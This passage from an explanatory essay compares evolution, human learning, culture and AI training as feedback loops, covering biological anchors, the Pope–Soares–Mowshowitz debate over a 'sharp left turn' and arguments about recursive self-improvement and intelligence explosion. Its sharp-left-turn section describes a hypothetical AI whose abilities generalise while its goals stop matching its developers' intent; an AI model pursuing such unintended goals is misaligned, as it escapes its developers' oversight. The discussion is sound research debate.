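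*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and gives about 52 bits per second for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text. These differences are small compared with a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

A more serious dispute is over what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the figure covers only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). People constantly adjust many muscles to keep their balance as they walk, and the description "walked across the room"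 leaves out almost all of those adjustments.

Zheng and Meister do consider unconscious learning, using an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. The kittens saw edges whose orientations fell within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that range perfectly takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits, so a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information. But the example concerns one simple statistic, and an animal may learn much more about particular places, faces and voices without attending to them.

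How much a learner keeps is the most important number for comparing feedback loops. The figure of 10 bits per second overstates it, because a typist forgets most of what they type. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits, which is less than the genome's maximum capacity.

### Lifetimes of computation

AI training takes in far more text than a person can. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four characters per token and one bit per character, that is about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need about 200,000 years to take in that much. But the model cannot retain all of it. Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models of this type can store about 3.6 bits per weight. For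 405 billion weights, that is about 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or about 2% of the information in the text.

Reinforcement learning can be much slower. An attempt graded only as pass or fail yields at most one bit of information, whether it took a second or a day. Developers make up for this by running many attempts in parallel, much as evolution tests many variants at once in a large population.

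The best-known comparison between AI and biology counts operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that would transform the world. Two of its reference points, or "anchors", came from the loops in this comparison:

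- **One human lifetime, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations.** Cotra took the brain to perform the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and multiplied by 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years.
- **All of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations.** This covers the nervous systems of all animals, at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second in total, for some 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

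In the forecast, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates based on how much training neural networks of a given size need.

Language models passed the lifetime figure in 2022, when Google used about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train PaLM. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 500 of Cotra's lifetimes. Developers seldom publish such numbers now, and the largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger. The evolution figure is still about 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's.

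Passing the lifetime figure showed that developers could use as much computation as Cotra attributed to a growing human brain. It also counted against the simplest version of the anchor, in which matching that amount would be enough, because PaLM could not do most of what a 32-year-old can. Cotra had expected early AI training to be less efficient than the brain.

This comparison did not show how efficiently AI learns compared with people. First, evolution had already shaped a baby's brain before birth, and the lifetime figure leaves out the computation that took. Midler and Vazquez's networks also learned fast because of thousands of generations of evolution. Second, nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, on which Cotra relied, gave a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> per second. The lifetime figure could therefore be anywhere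 between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which means AI passed it at some point between the late 2010s and 2025.

The evolution figure is even less certain. It leaves out the weather, food and predators that tested the animals, which a computer would have to simulate too. But most of those nervous systems were keeping animals alive, not searching for better brains, so a deliberate search might need far less computation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that matching a total means little, and that one might as well predict when human-level AI will arrive from the brain's 20-watt power use.

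### Why the units do not convert

A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits of information. The thief from Cziko's example needs 5,000 guesses on average to find it, but 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would always be enough. So the number of operations needed to gain a bit depends on how informative each test is and how well the searcher uses the result.

By the totals above, evolution used 10<sup>41</sup> operations to produce a human genome of at most 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or more than 10<sup>31</sup> operations per bit. A human lifetime, with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and at most 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, comes to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per bit. These figures differ by a factor of more than 10<sup>17</sup>. Better data would change them, but it would not produce a fixed ratio of operations to bits.

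The number of bits a system gathers also doesn't measure its useful capability. The world record holder in one memory event recalled 1,467 random binary digits, which are 1,467 bits with no practical use, whereas a doctor can learn which of two drugs works from a single bit. The amount of computation doesn't measure capability either. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 with around 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, and it could only play Go.

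Bits per round are therefore only a rough guide to how fast a loop improves anything.

| Loop | One round | Information per round | What it retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Months in a finch, 25 to 30 years in humans | From 0.29 bits (Kimura) to 600 bits (Hledík and colleagues, hypothetical case) | DNA, for as long as the lineage lasts |
| Development (debatable) | Hours to years | About 2 bits in the kitten example (Zheng and Meister) | Body and brain, for one life |
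| Individual learning | Seconds to days | About 10 bits per second at best, most of it soon forgotten | Changes in the brain, for one life |
| Culture | Minutes to a generation | Tens of bits per second for each listener or reader | Memories, writing and objects that can outlast the learner |
| AI pretraining | Seconds per step | Up to tens of millions of bits of text, only partly stored | Weights, which can be copied exactly |
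| AI reinforcement learning | Seconds to days per attempt | At most 1 bit if the score is pass or fail | Weights, which can be copied exactly |
| New generation of AI models | Typically months | No agreed estimate | Code, data and know-how, sometimes weights |

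## Which parts of AI resemble evolution, learning and culture?

Cotra's evolution anchor is 10<sup>17</sup> times as large as the lifetime anchor because each compares AI training to a different biological loop. Researchers still disagree about which comparison is better, and their answer affects what they expect. If training resembles evolution, it might produce a faster learner that outpaces it, much as human culture outpaced genetic change. That history is less relevant if training resembles one long lifetime of learning.

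Both comparisons find something like genes, a lifetime and a culture in AI, but they find them in different places:

| In living things | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training adjusts the weights | Researchers change the code and settings |
| Genes | Weights | Code and settings |
| A lifetime of learning | What a model picks up while in use | Training |
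| Culture | Notes and files saved for later use | Data saved for training later models |

We can test each comparison by asking what one round passes on to the next and who or what decides which changes stay.

### Training as evolution

A zebra foal can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have supplied most of that skill. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used this example in a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and called pretraining "crappy evolution". Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can give a model a lot of ability to start with by training it to imitate documents from the internet.

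This comparison works well for retention. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. In use, the model can still learn from whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but this doesn't change its weights. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggested testing GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by explaining something new to it, then opening a new chat and checking whether the information carries over. Like an animal's learning, the lesson disappears unless something outside the learner preserves it. Some products now save notes and feed them back to the model later, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, still lists continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining skill from use without losing older skills, as an open problem.

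The comparison is weaker for selection. Natural selection tests whole organisms and gets little information from each one, while backpropagation calculates a useful change for every weight at once. The weights are also a poor match for genes. Patel objected that they correspond to a finished brain, whereas a genome is far too small to hold one and has to grow it. On this view, evolution gave people a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining gives models the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds general methods for solving problems, and that models might work better with fewer of the facts.

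The amount of data used to train language models, however, looks more like evolution's than a child's. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the Yale philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026) imagines an unbroken chain of parents and children who each hear 20,000 words a day, which comes to 730 billion words over 100,000 years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and later models on trillions, while a standard estimate for a growing child is about 100 million words. But those 730 billion words could affect the genes only by affecting who survived and had children. Even at the highest limit that Hledík and colleagues calculated, 600 bits per generation, the 4,000 generations in that period would have added no more than 2.4 million bits to the genome.

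### Training as a lifetime

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, prefers to compare the genome to the code that developers write to train a model. In Byrnes's example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, training corresponds to everything a person learns in life, and the trained player to an adult. Evolution has only a minor counterpart, such as an automatic search for the best values of a few settings.

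The sizes now fit better, since training code is tiny next to the weights it produces, just as the genome is tiny next to the brain. But the comparison fails on retention. An adult finch's brain dies with the finch, while a developer can copy a model's weights exactly and run thousands of copies the same day, as if every chick could hatch with the brain of the best singer in the flock. Nothing in biology copies a brain this way, so weights have no good counterpart in either comparison.

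Selection also works differently in AI development than in evolution. Researchers have reasons for the changes they try, and they can often test an idea on a small scale before committing to it, which evolution cannot do. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models it had trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation.

For this reason Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who stands for the programmers of a future AI. Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, giving it a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests a few groups of humans in Africa, is satisfied and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraception and people who explore video games instead of their surroundings. A made-up story isn't evidence about AI, but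 this one illustrates how someone can choose every part of a learning process deliberately and still fail to predict what the learner will want or do after it has changed its own surroundings.

### How a slow process can produce a fast learner

Both comparisons apply to meta-learning, which means learning how to learn. In Grimmer's account, a network begins each training run with starting weights $\theta_0$, and an inner loop uses a learning algorithm $A$ to adjust them step by step. After the run, an outer loop discards the trained weights, makes a small improvement to $\theta_0$ or to $A$, and starts another run. Midler and Vazquez's fast-learning networks evolved in much the same way.

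The outer loop needs a standard for judging a training run. A well-known method called MAML, published in 2017, uses the network's performance at the end of the run, like a final exam. A later version, MAML++, adds up its performance at every step, like marks for regular coursework:

$$M(\theta_0, A) = \sum_n L(\theta_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ denotes the weights after $n$ steps, and $L$ measures how well the network performs. A higher $L$ is better, unlike the loss in ordinary training.

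Grimmer shows how evolution could select by the coursework standard. If every failure in childhood carries some risk of death, the chance of growing up is the product of the chances of surviving each stage, and its logarithm is a sum of the same form as $M$. Suppose two young animals end up equally skilled, but one learns quickly and has a 90%, 95% and 99% chance of surviving three successive stages of childhood, while the other learns slowly and has a 70%, 90% and 99% chance. A final exam would not distinguish them, but 85% of the fast learners survive to adulthood and only 62% of the slow ones. Selection therefore favours fast learning, which is the Baldwin effect's first phase in another form. This simple model leaves out the parents who feed and protect many young animals while they fail, which weakens the selection pressure.

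Developers of language models don't usually run an outer loop of this kind, but pretraining produces a similar result. A model trained on enough text can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context window, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given pairs of numbers that lie on a straight line, a suitably trained network can work out the line and complete the next pair. Patel compared pretraining to evolution because both are slow processes that set up a faster one that seems to work differently. Karpathy was not sure that the faster process does work differently, and recalled research in which networks that learned from such pairs appeared to carry out a small version of gradient descent internally.

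Llama 3 can take in far more information per token from its context window than from its training text. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, while each token in the context window occupies 320 kilobytes of working memory, 35 million times as much. That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in learning, because a token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits of new information, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes holds the model's calculations about it. Still, 17 bits is more than 200 times 0.07, which fits Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy recollection and the context window as working memory.

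A network that seems to learn quickly can also be mostly reusing features it already has. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, a follow-up to MAML that the AI researcher Quintin Pope points to, removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance. The outer loop had apparently found features that already suited the new tasks, so the network had little left to learn.

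### Saved data as culture

Cumulative culture needs learners to keep most of what earlier learners found, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose that each generation discovers $n$ useful things and passes on a share $r$ of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge then changes according to

$$K_{t+1} = rK_t + n$$

and levels off at $n/(1-r)$. With ten discoveries per generation and half of all knowledge passed on, the stock stops growing at 20. With 90% passed on it reaches 100, and with 99% it reaches 1,000. Only if nothing is lost does it grow for ever. A species can therefore have traditions for a million years without building much on them, and a modest improvement in copying can matter a great deal if copying is already good.

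Computers copy files exactly, so AI data can be passed on with almost no loss. People have written most pretraining text so far, but models now produce some of the training data for their successors, including worked solutions that automatic tests have checked. A later model can start from what an earlier one worked out, as a student starts from a textbook.

The selection of data is less reliable. People choose what to publish, companies filter it, and increasingly other models grade it. Byrnes divides scientific and cultural progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. A collection can grow very large without the last two steps, but it may get worse, as image searches have when they return misleading AI-generated pictures. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output stop improving and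 can deteriorate, although careful selection may prevent this.

People can select ideas without an outside test. Byrnes imagines locking mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell when an idea makes sense, and that ability improves with use. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that public AI models lacked most of this ability. A person who notices a mistake stops believing it, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out, but a model's correction lasted only for one context window unless its developers trained it again. AI has since become much better at mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These results show that models can produce a lot of new knowledge in a field with an excellent test. They are weaker evidence about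 subjects such as economics or military strategy, which have no proof checker.

### The sharp left turn

Some people see human history as a warning that AI could improve suddenly. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well far outside the conditions of its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He expects the system's alignment, the match between its goals and what its developers intended, to fail at the same time, and calls the two changes together the "sharp left turn".

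The main evidence comes from evolution, which Soares describes as the one real example of intelligence developing. Natural selection worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years, and then one species built machines that let it fly faster, higher and with heavier loads than any other. Selection had favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people invented contraception. Soares adds that the argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, because humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

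Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans made such a jump but argues that its cause is missing from AI. In most species, what animals learn dies with them, and only slight changes in the population's genes carry over. Human culture let some learning survive. Because brains learn far faster than genes change, passing on even a little of that learning was enough to greatly speed up progress.

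Pope illustrates this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture permanently, culture still gains more than 100,000 updates for each step of genetic evolution. He considers the estimate conservative because he thinks a brain's update is probably also better than a genetic one.

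The calculation makes the direction of the effect believable but not its size, because the number of updates does not measure the amount of knowledge gained. Children mostly learn things their parents already knew, such as how to walk or recognise a face, and preserving these a second time adds nothing to the culture. The size of the effect depends on how much each generation learns that is both new and useful to others, which is certainly a small share of the 1.2 billion.

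Pope next argues that AI developers put most of their computation into a single large training run and keep the results in the weights. Evolution's process is more like training billions of learners briefly, deleting them all and keeping one small adjustment. A new AI model often does start from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If each uses four times as much, all the earlier runs together used one third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3), so even perfect reuse of the old work would be a small gain. Pope therefore thinks AI has no remaining loss of learning as large as the one culture removed.

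Pope also says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a learner inside a slower search, give the learner billions of times as much computation as the search, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this absurd engineering. Researchers have tried two-level methods, including automatic searches for better network designs, and have found no reason to divide computation so unevenly.

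This works better for training than for use. A model loses most of what it learns in one conversation, the same kind of loss that culture reduced in humans. Kulveit made the related complaint that current AI learns very inefficiently compared with what is possible. If developers solve continual learning, millions of copies of a model could contribute to a common store of knowledge. But nobody has shown that these copies now lose anything close to a billion times as much as training already captures.

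### Was culture really the cause?

Kulveit disputes Pope's version of evolutionary history. Animals have many ways of passing things on outside their genes. Parents teach and the young imitate, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. Such channels have evolved repeatedly, so if preserving more of what brains learn was so valuable, it is odd that no earlier species took full advantage of them.

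Kulveit cites the example of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10% of the cells in some areas of the monkey's brain, which suggests plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. But neuroscientists disagree about what mirror neurons do, and monkeys don't imitate much, so the example is less convincing than the general point about how common the channels are.

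Pope replied that the other species' channels already carry all they can, giving each generation a fixed head start over what its genes alone provide. In the equation above, those species have reached the ceiling, and only humans retain enough for the stock to keep rising. Kulveit answered that animals' ability to copy their parents has not reached its limit, and that something else must have held the other species back.

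That something may have been a particular invention. Kulveit imagines a 128-bit spell that makes anyone who recites it 50% fitter. A species could easily have the capacity to pass on 128 bits and still spend a million years without finding the right ones. Symbolic language might be such an invention. It lets people send more information through the channels they already had, as a modem does with an old telephone line. If so, progress could jump after a single discovery, even if little learning had been wasted beforehand, and AI might still have similar discoveries to come.

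Comparing modern people with chimpanzees won't show whether an unusual talent for absorbing knowledge led to culture or resulted from it, because human genes have had roughly ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture. Kulveit compares this to the origin of dogs, which nobody would explain by saying that the ancestors of chihuahuas were unusually loyal.

The dates fit neither account well. Stone tools are more than 2.5 million years old and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing a little over 5,000. This looks more like several changes, each of which sped up what came next, than the removal of one barrier. Pope later said his argument needs the wasted learning only as a necessary condition for rapid progress, and that other conditions also had to be right. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves more room for AI to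 make its own jump.

### Does the human past count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) questioned the reasoning more than the biology. It argued that past cases nearly always differ from new ones in their causes, so rejecting every comparison where the causes differ would exclude most arguments from history. Mowshowitz also saw no reason why the inner learner should need billions of times as much computation, or why anyone should have to create it on purpose, since it would only have to be better than the process that made it.

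Pope does not rule out very fast progress in AI, and he describes two ways it could happen. AI could contribute more and more to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time its contributions exceed those of people. AI could also seek out its own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

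Mowshowitz thought both of these looked a lot like culture, since people also worked out how to teach one another and make special material for their children to learn from. He also didn't see why the gains should be modest if many copies of a human-level researcher could work at a computer's speed. Even a gradual handover lasting a few years would be abrupt compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation or the millennia of farming.

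Mowshowitz and Pope disagreed most sharply over whether the jump in human abilities is evidence that AI's abilities will jump too. Mowshowitz argued that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, we would surely expect AI's to do the same, so the jump that did happen must be evidence for a jump in AI. Pope answered that steady growth was never a real possibility, because the way evolution works made a jump almost certain once culture took hold, whether or not intelligent systems in general tend to jump.

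They disagree about how likely a jump in human history was if there is no general tendency to jump. Suppose someone thinks such a tendency is 50% likely, and that it would have made the human jump certain. By Bayes' theorem, the human case should raise their belief in the tendency to 91% if the jump had only a 10% chance without it, but to only 51% if the jump had a 95% chance without it, as Pope more or less maintains.

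But Pope's high figure depends on his explanation of the human jump, which Kulveit gave good reasons to doubt. If someone thinks that Pope's explanation is 70% likely to be right, and that a jump would otherwise have had a 10% chance, they should put the chance of a human jump without any general tendency at 73%. The human jump then raises their belief in the tendency from 50% to 58%. So the human past is weak evidence for a jump in AI, and little evidence of when one would come or how large it would be.

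Mowshowitz accepted that he had read Pope's claim too broadly, and he and Pope agreed that modeling the actual causes is better than counting similarities. Pope also pointed out that a sharp left turn requires both a sudden gain in generality and a failure of alignment, not just fast progress. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to the details of AI. But he thinks Pope pays too much attention to how much information passes between generations and too little to how learners select ideas and build on them, since human progress continued after culture began.

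### Designs, data and teamwork

Genewein and colleagues draw on both biology and culture. They divide recursive self-improvement into three mechanisms, modelled on the processes they think made humans more capable, and expect that AI could use all three at once.

In AI, the process that resembles genetic evolution changes designs, including code, training algorithms and chips. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a computer program, scores them with automatic tests, and uses the best versions as the starting point for more changes. It has found improvements to chip circuits and faster ways to multiply matrices, which is the main calculation in AI training. An important difference from evolution is that genetic mutations are random, while the model's proposals draw on its training in programming.

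The memetic mechanism, named after "memes", Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture, works on reusable data. This includes papers, proofs, software tools and saved reasoning, if they save a later model some work. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by training on games it played against itself, while its design stayed fixed. Genewein and colleagues also include data that a model looks up while working, so this kind of improvement doesn't always require another training run.

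The cooperative mechanism is specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to spend his days farming or hunting, even with a complete library. Specialisation frees up time and resources, which can support a larger group with more specialists. An AI example is a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs by having several agents propose hypotheses and compete in a tournament. So far this resembles human specialisation only loosely. Genewein and colleagues say that the specialists in today's AI teams are often one general model with different instructions, and that much of the benefit comes from doing many things in parallel. They leave open whether that will change. For the gains to compound, a team would also have to use the resources it saves to improve itself.

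Culture and cooperation produced most of the recent growth in human capabilities because genes change slowly. Even if someone could edit the right gene in an embryo, they would wait 20 years or more to see the effect on an adult mind. An AI system's design is a set of files, so a researcher or another AI system can change one line, train a small model, and compare the results within hours. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the genetic mechanism, which in AI means changing the system's design, could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Human history offers the least guidance on this mechanism because people have never been able to redesign their brains and then use the improved brains to design better ones.

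## Would AI that improves AI be a new kind of loop?

People thought about machines that redesign machines long before anyone could build one. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, raised the idea in a lecture at IBM. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

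In the lecture, Good also described type II learning, in which a learner improves how it learns. Researchers now call this meta-learning. A finch would be doing it if it got better at practising.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the best-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

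Only the first step follows from the definition. A machine that designs better than any one person may still be unable to design something better than itself, especially if thousands of people designed it. Each improvement could also be harder to find than the last. The argument also needs the assumption that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis. Good thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human intelligence would make it ultraintelligent, but he gave no evidence for this.

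### Thinking as a faster test

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared AI with earlier changes in how living things solve problems. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection, because possible solutions have to be tested in the real world. Humans, like Dennett's Popperian creatures, can test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run these mental tests much faster than humans do. Vinge expected the result to differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals, and said he would be surprised if this change came before 2005 or after 2030.

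A mental test is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. If an engineer misunderstands how steel bends, thinking faster will get them to the wrong answer sooner.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that ran much faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a thousand years of thought in under nine hours. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, which speed alone might never produce, just as a dog's mind could run for a thousand years without arriving at a human insight.

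### The protected level

In his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain what would make the loop itself different. He described evolution and intelligence as optimisers, processes that find rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. For example, almost no random arrangement of a car's parts would drive.

Mutation and selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than that cycle, but cats did not change it. A few of evolution's products did, including cells, DNA and sex, and biologists organise the history of life around them. Science has likewise produced much knowledge and technology, while the human brain has kept the same basic parts it had when farming began. Writing and the scientific method help people think, but they affect the brain itself only slightly. For example, stating Bayes' theorem for the first time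 did not make that person's brain follow it. Yudkowsky calls the part that does the optimising, and stays almost unchanged, a protected level.

An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such protected level. The laws of physics would still limit it, but it could improve every part of itself that did the optimising. Yudkowsky compares this to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already travelled, so that the distance grows exponentially instead of at a steady rate. He calls all this reasoning by analogy, useful at best for qualitative predictions.

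The argument has five premises:

1. Evolution and science have improved their products while the optimiser stayed almost the same.
2. An AI could improve its own optimiser.
3. A better optimiser speeds up progress more than better products do.
4. Further gains in intelligence do not become steeply more expensive.
5. A process that feeds its gains back into itself will either stall or take off.

### Can an AI rewrite itself?

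Evolution's optimiser has changed more than a short list of major events suggests, because selection also alters development, and with it the variation that later selection can act on. The brain has been better protected from change, though not completely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times as fast since farming began, although much of this change may concern digestion and skin colour rather than the brain. Learning to read also changes the brain's connections, but Yudkowsky's own claim is about how the brain learns, which schooling does not change.

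AI training methods have no such protection, because people and AI systems can edit the code. But a modern language model's abilities depend on billions of weights that no programmer wrote and nobody can read like a program. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay instead describes a hypothetical AI that fully understands its own code and design. Good came closer to modern models in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn rather like a child.

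To produce a better researcher, a model of this kind or its developers must change the code or data and train a new model, rather than just edit a few lines and restart. Training takes time and chips, which slows the loop, but the loop can still continue because the new model can then take over the research.

### Did better optimisers speed up history?

The economist Robin Hanson tested Yudkowsky's idea against the past. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange, mostly from blogs in 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself explosively.

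Hanson reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest increases in growth, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, perhaps two were changes to the optimiser. Evidence from later periods is better and suggests that growth sped up by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Writing came thousands of years after farming began, so it can't have caused the speed-up that came with farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution, and Hanson instead attributes that revolution to networks of specialists.

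Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to predict growth rates, because a better design does not always lead to more of anything. For example, a new kind of wolf that used 10% more energy but hunted 20% better would replace the old kind, and the same supply of prey would then feed fewer wolves. He also thought that farming had partly improved the optimiser, by supporting a hundred times as many people and feeding specialists.

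Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change to the optimiser to speed things up in future if past changes had not visibly done so. Yudkowsky said he needed only coarse predictions, which require a much looser fit to the data. That protects his theory from Hanson's evidence, but the theory also loses most of the support that history could have provided.

Other things being equal, a better optimiser still plausibly makes faster progress. Hanson accepts this but doubts that the effect is very large. An AI could change everything about itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky agrees that a weak AI would make no progress, like a chimpanzee trying to rewrite its own brain.

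### What did human intelligence cost?

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that successive gains in intelligence don't take exponentially more work. By his rough figures, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If the work required had been rising steeply, the later stage should have taken much longer than the earlier one.

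He admits that these three fossils are arbitrary markers. But brain size also grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate. And no other species has come close to humans, though he would expect some to if gains became increasingly hard to make. Among the millions of poisonous species, for example, none is far ahead of all the rest.

However, if selection was stronger in the later stage, elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection each stage took. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay treated the strength of selection as roughly constant. By 2013 he thought selection on brains had almost certainly increased, because the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. A million years in the later stage may therefore have involved far more selection than a million years in the earlier one.

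He thinks genetics limits how far this objection can go. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a whole population of $N$ individuals. If it succeeds, it takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs 875 generations. One with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and needs about 26,000 generations, or more than 600,000 years for humans. If later mutations had brought only tiny advantages, human intelligence would almost have stopped evolving.

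But these figures concern the number of offspring, not intelligence. If people preferred the cleverest partner, being very slightly cleverer could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky recognises this exception and gives it some weight. So real gains in intelligence could have become harder to achieve while selection continued to favour them.

A different problem is that nobody would be here to study human evolution if it had failed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in 2012, and Yudkowsky explains it by imagining a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes longer than five hours on average, some ten hours and others a hundred. Nearly everyone fails, but the few who succeed will typically have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on the easiest. If intelligent life needed several very unlikely steps, they should similarly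 be spread across Earth's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to expect such a step, so Yudkowsky concludes that any such steps came earlier.

That conclusion assumes that evolution could not start on the last lock until *Australopithecus* appeared. But apes, elephants, dolphins and crows may all have been ready to take the final step for many millions of years. If so, evolution worked on that lock for much longer, and observers still appeared soon after it opened.

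Evolution may also have favoured intelligence only under temporary conditions. Most animal lineages did not become steadily more intelligent, so the human line is a favourable case that we picked in hindsight. This makes the speed of human evolution a less useful guide to how hard intelligence normally is to produce. Temporary conditions matter less for AI, because developers can keep selecting for ability as long as they like.

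Even if the difficulty of increasing intelligence stayed steady for evolution, it might not for AI. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each stage easier than evolution did because they can plan ahead. For example, they often use wheels, which evolution has almost never produced. But some stages could be much easier and others only slightly. The human brain also looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with adjustments, so the fossils may be better evidence about making a brain bigger than about redesigning how it learns. The evidence counts against a sudden, steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, but it is of little use for estimating the difficulty above that level, where an intelligence explosion would take place.

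### Flatline or blow up

In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process that can improve other processes should either stall or explode once it works on itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

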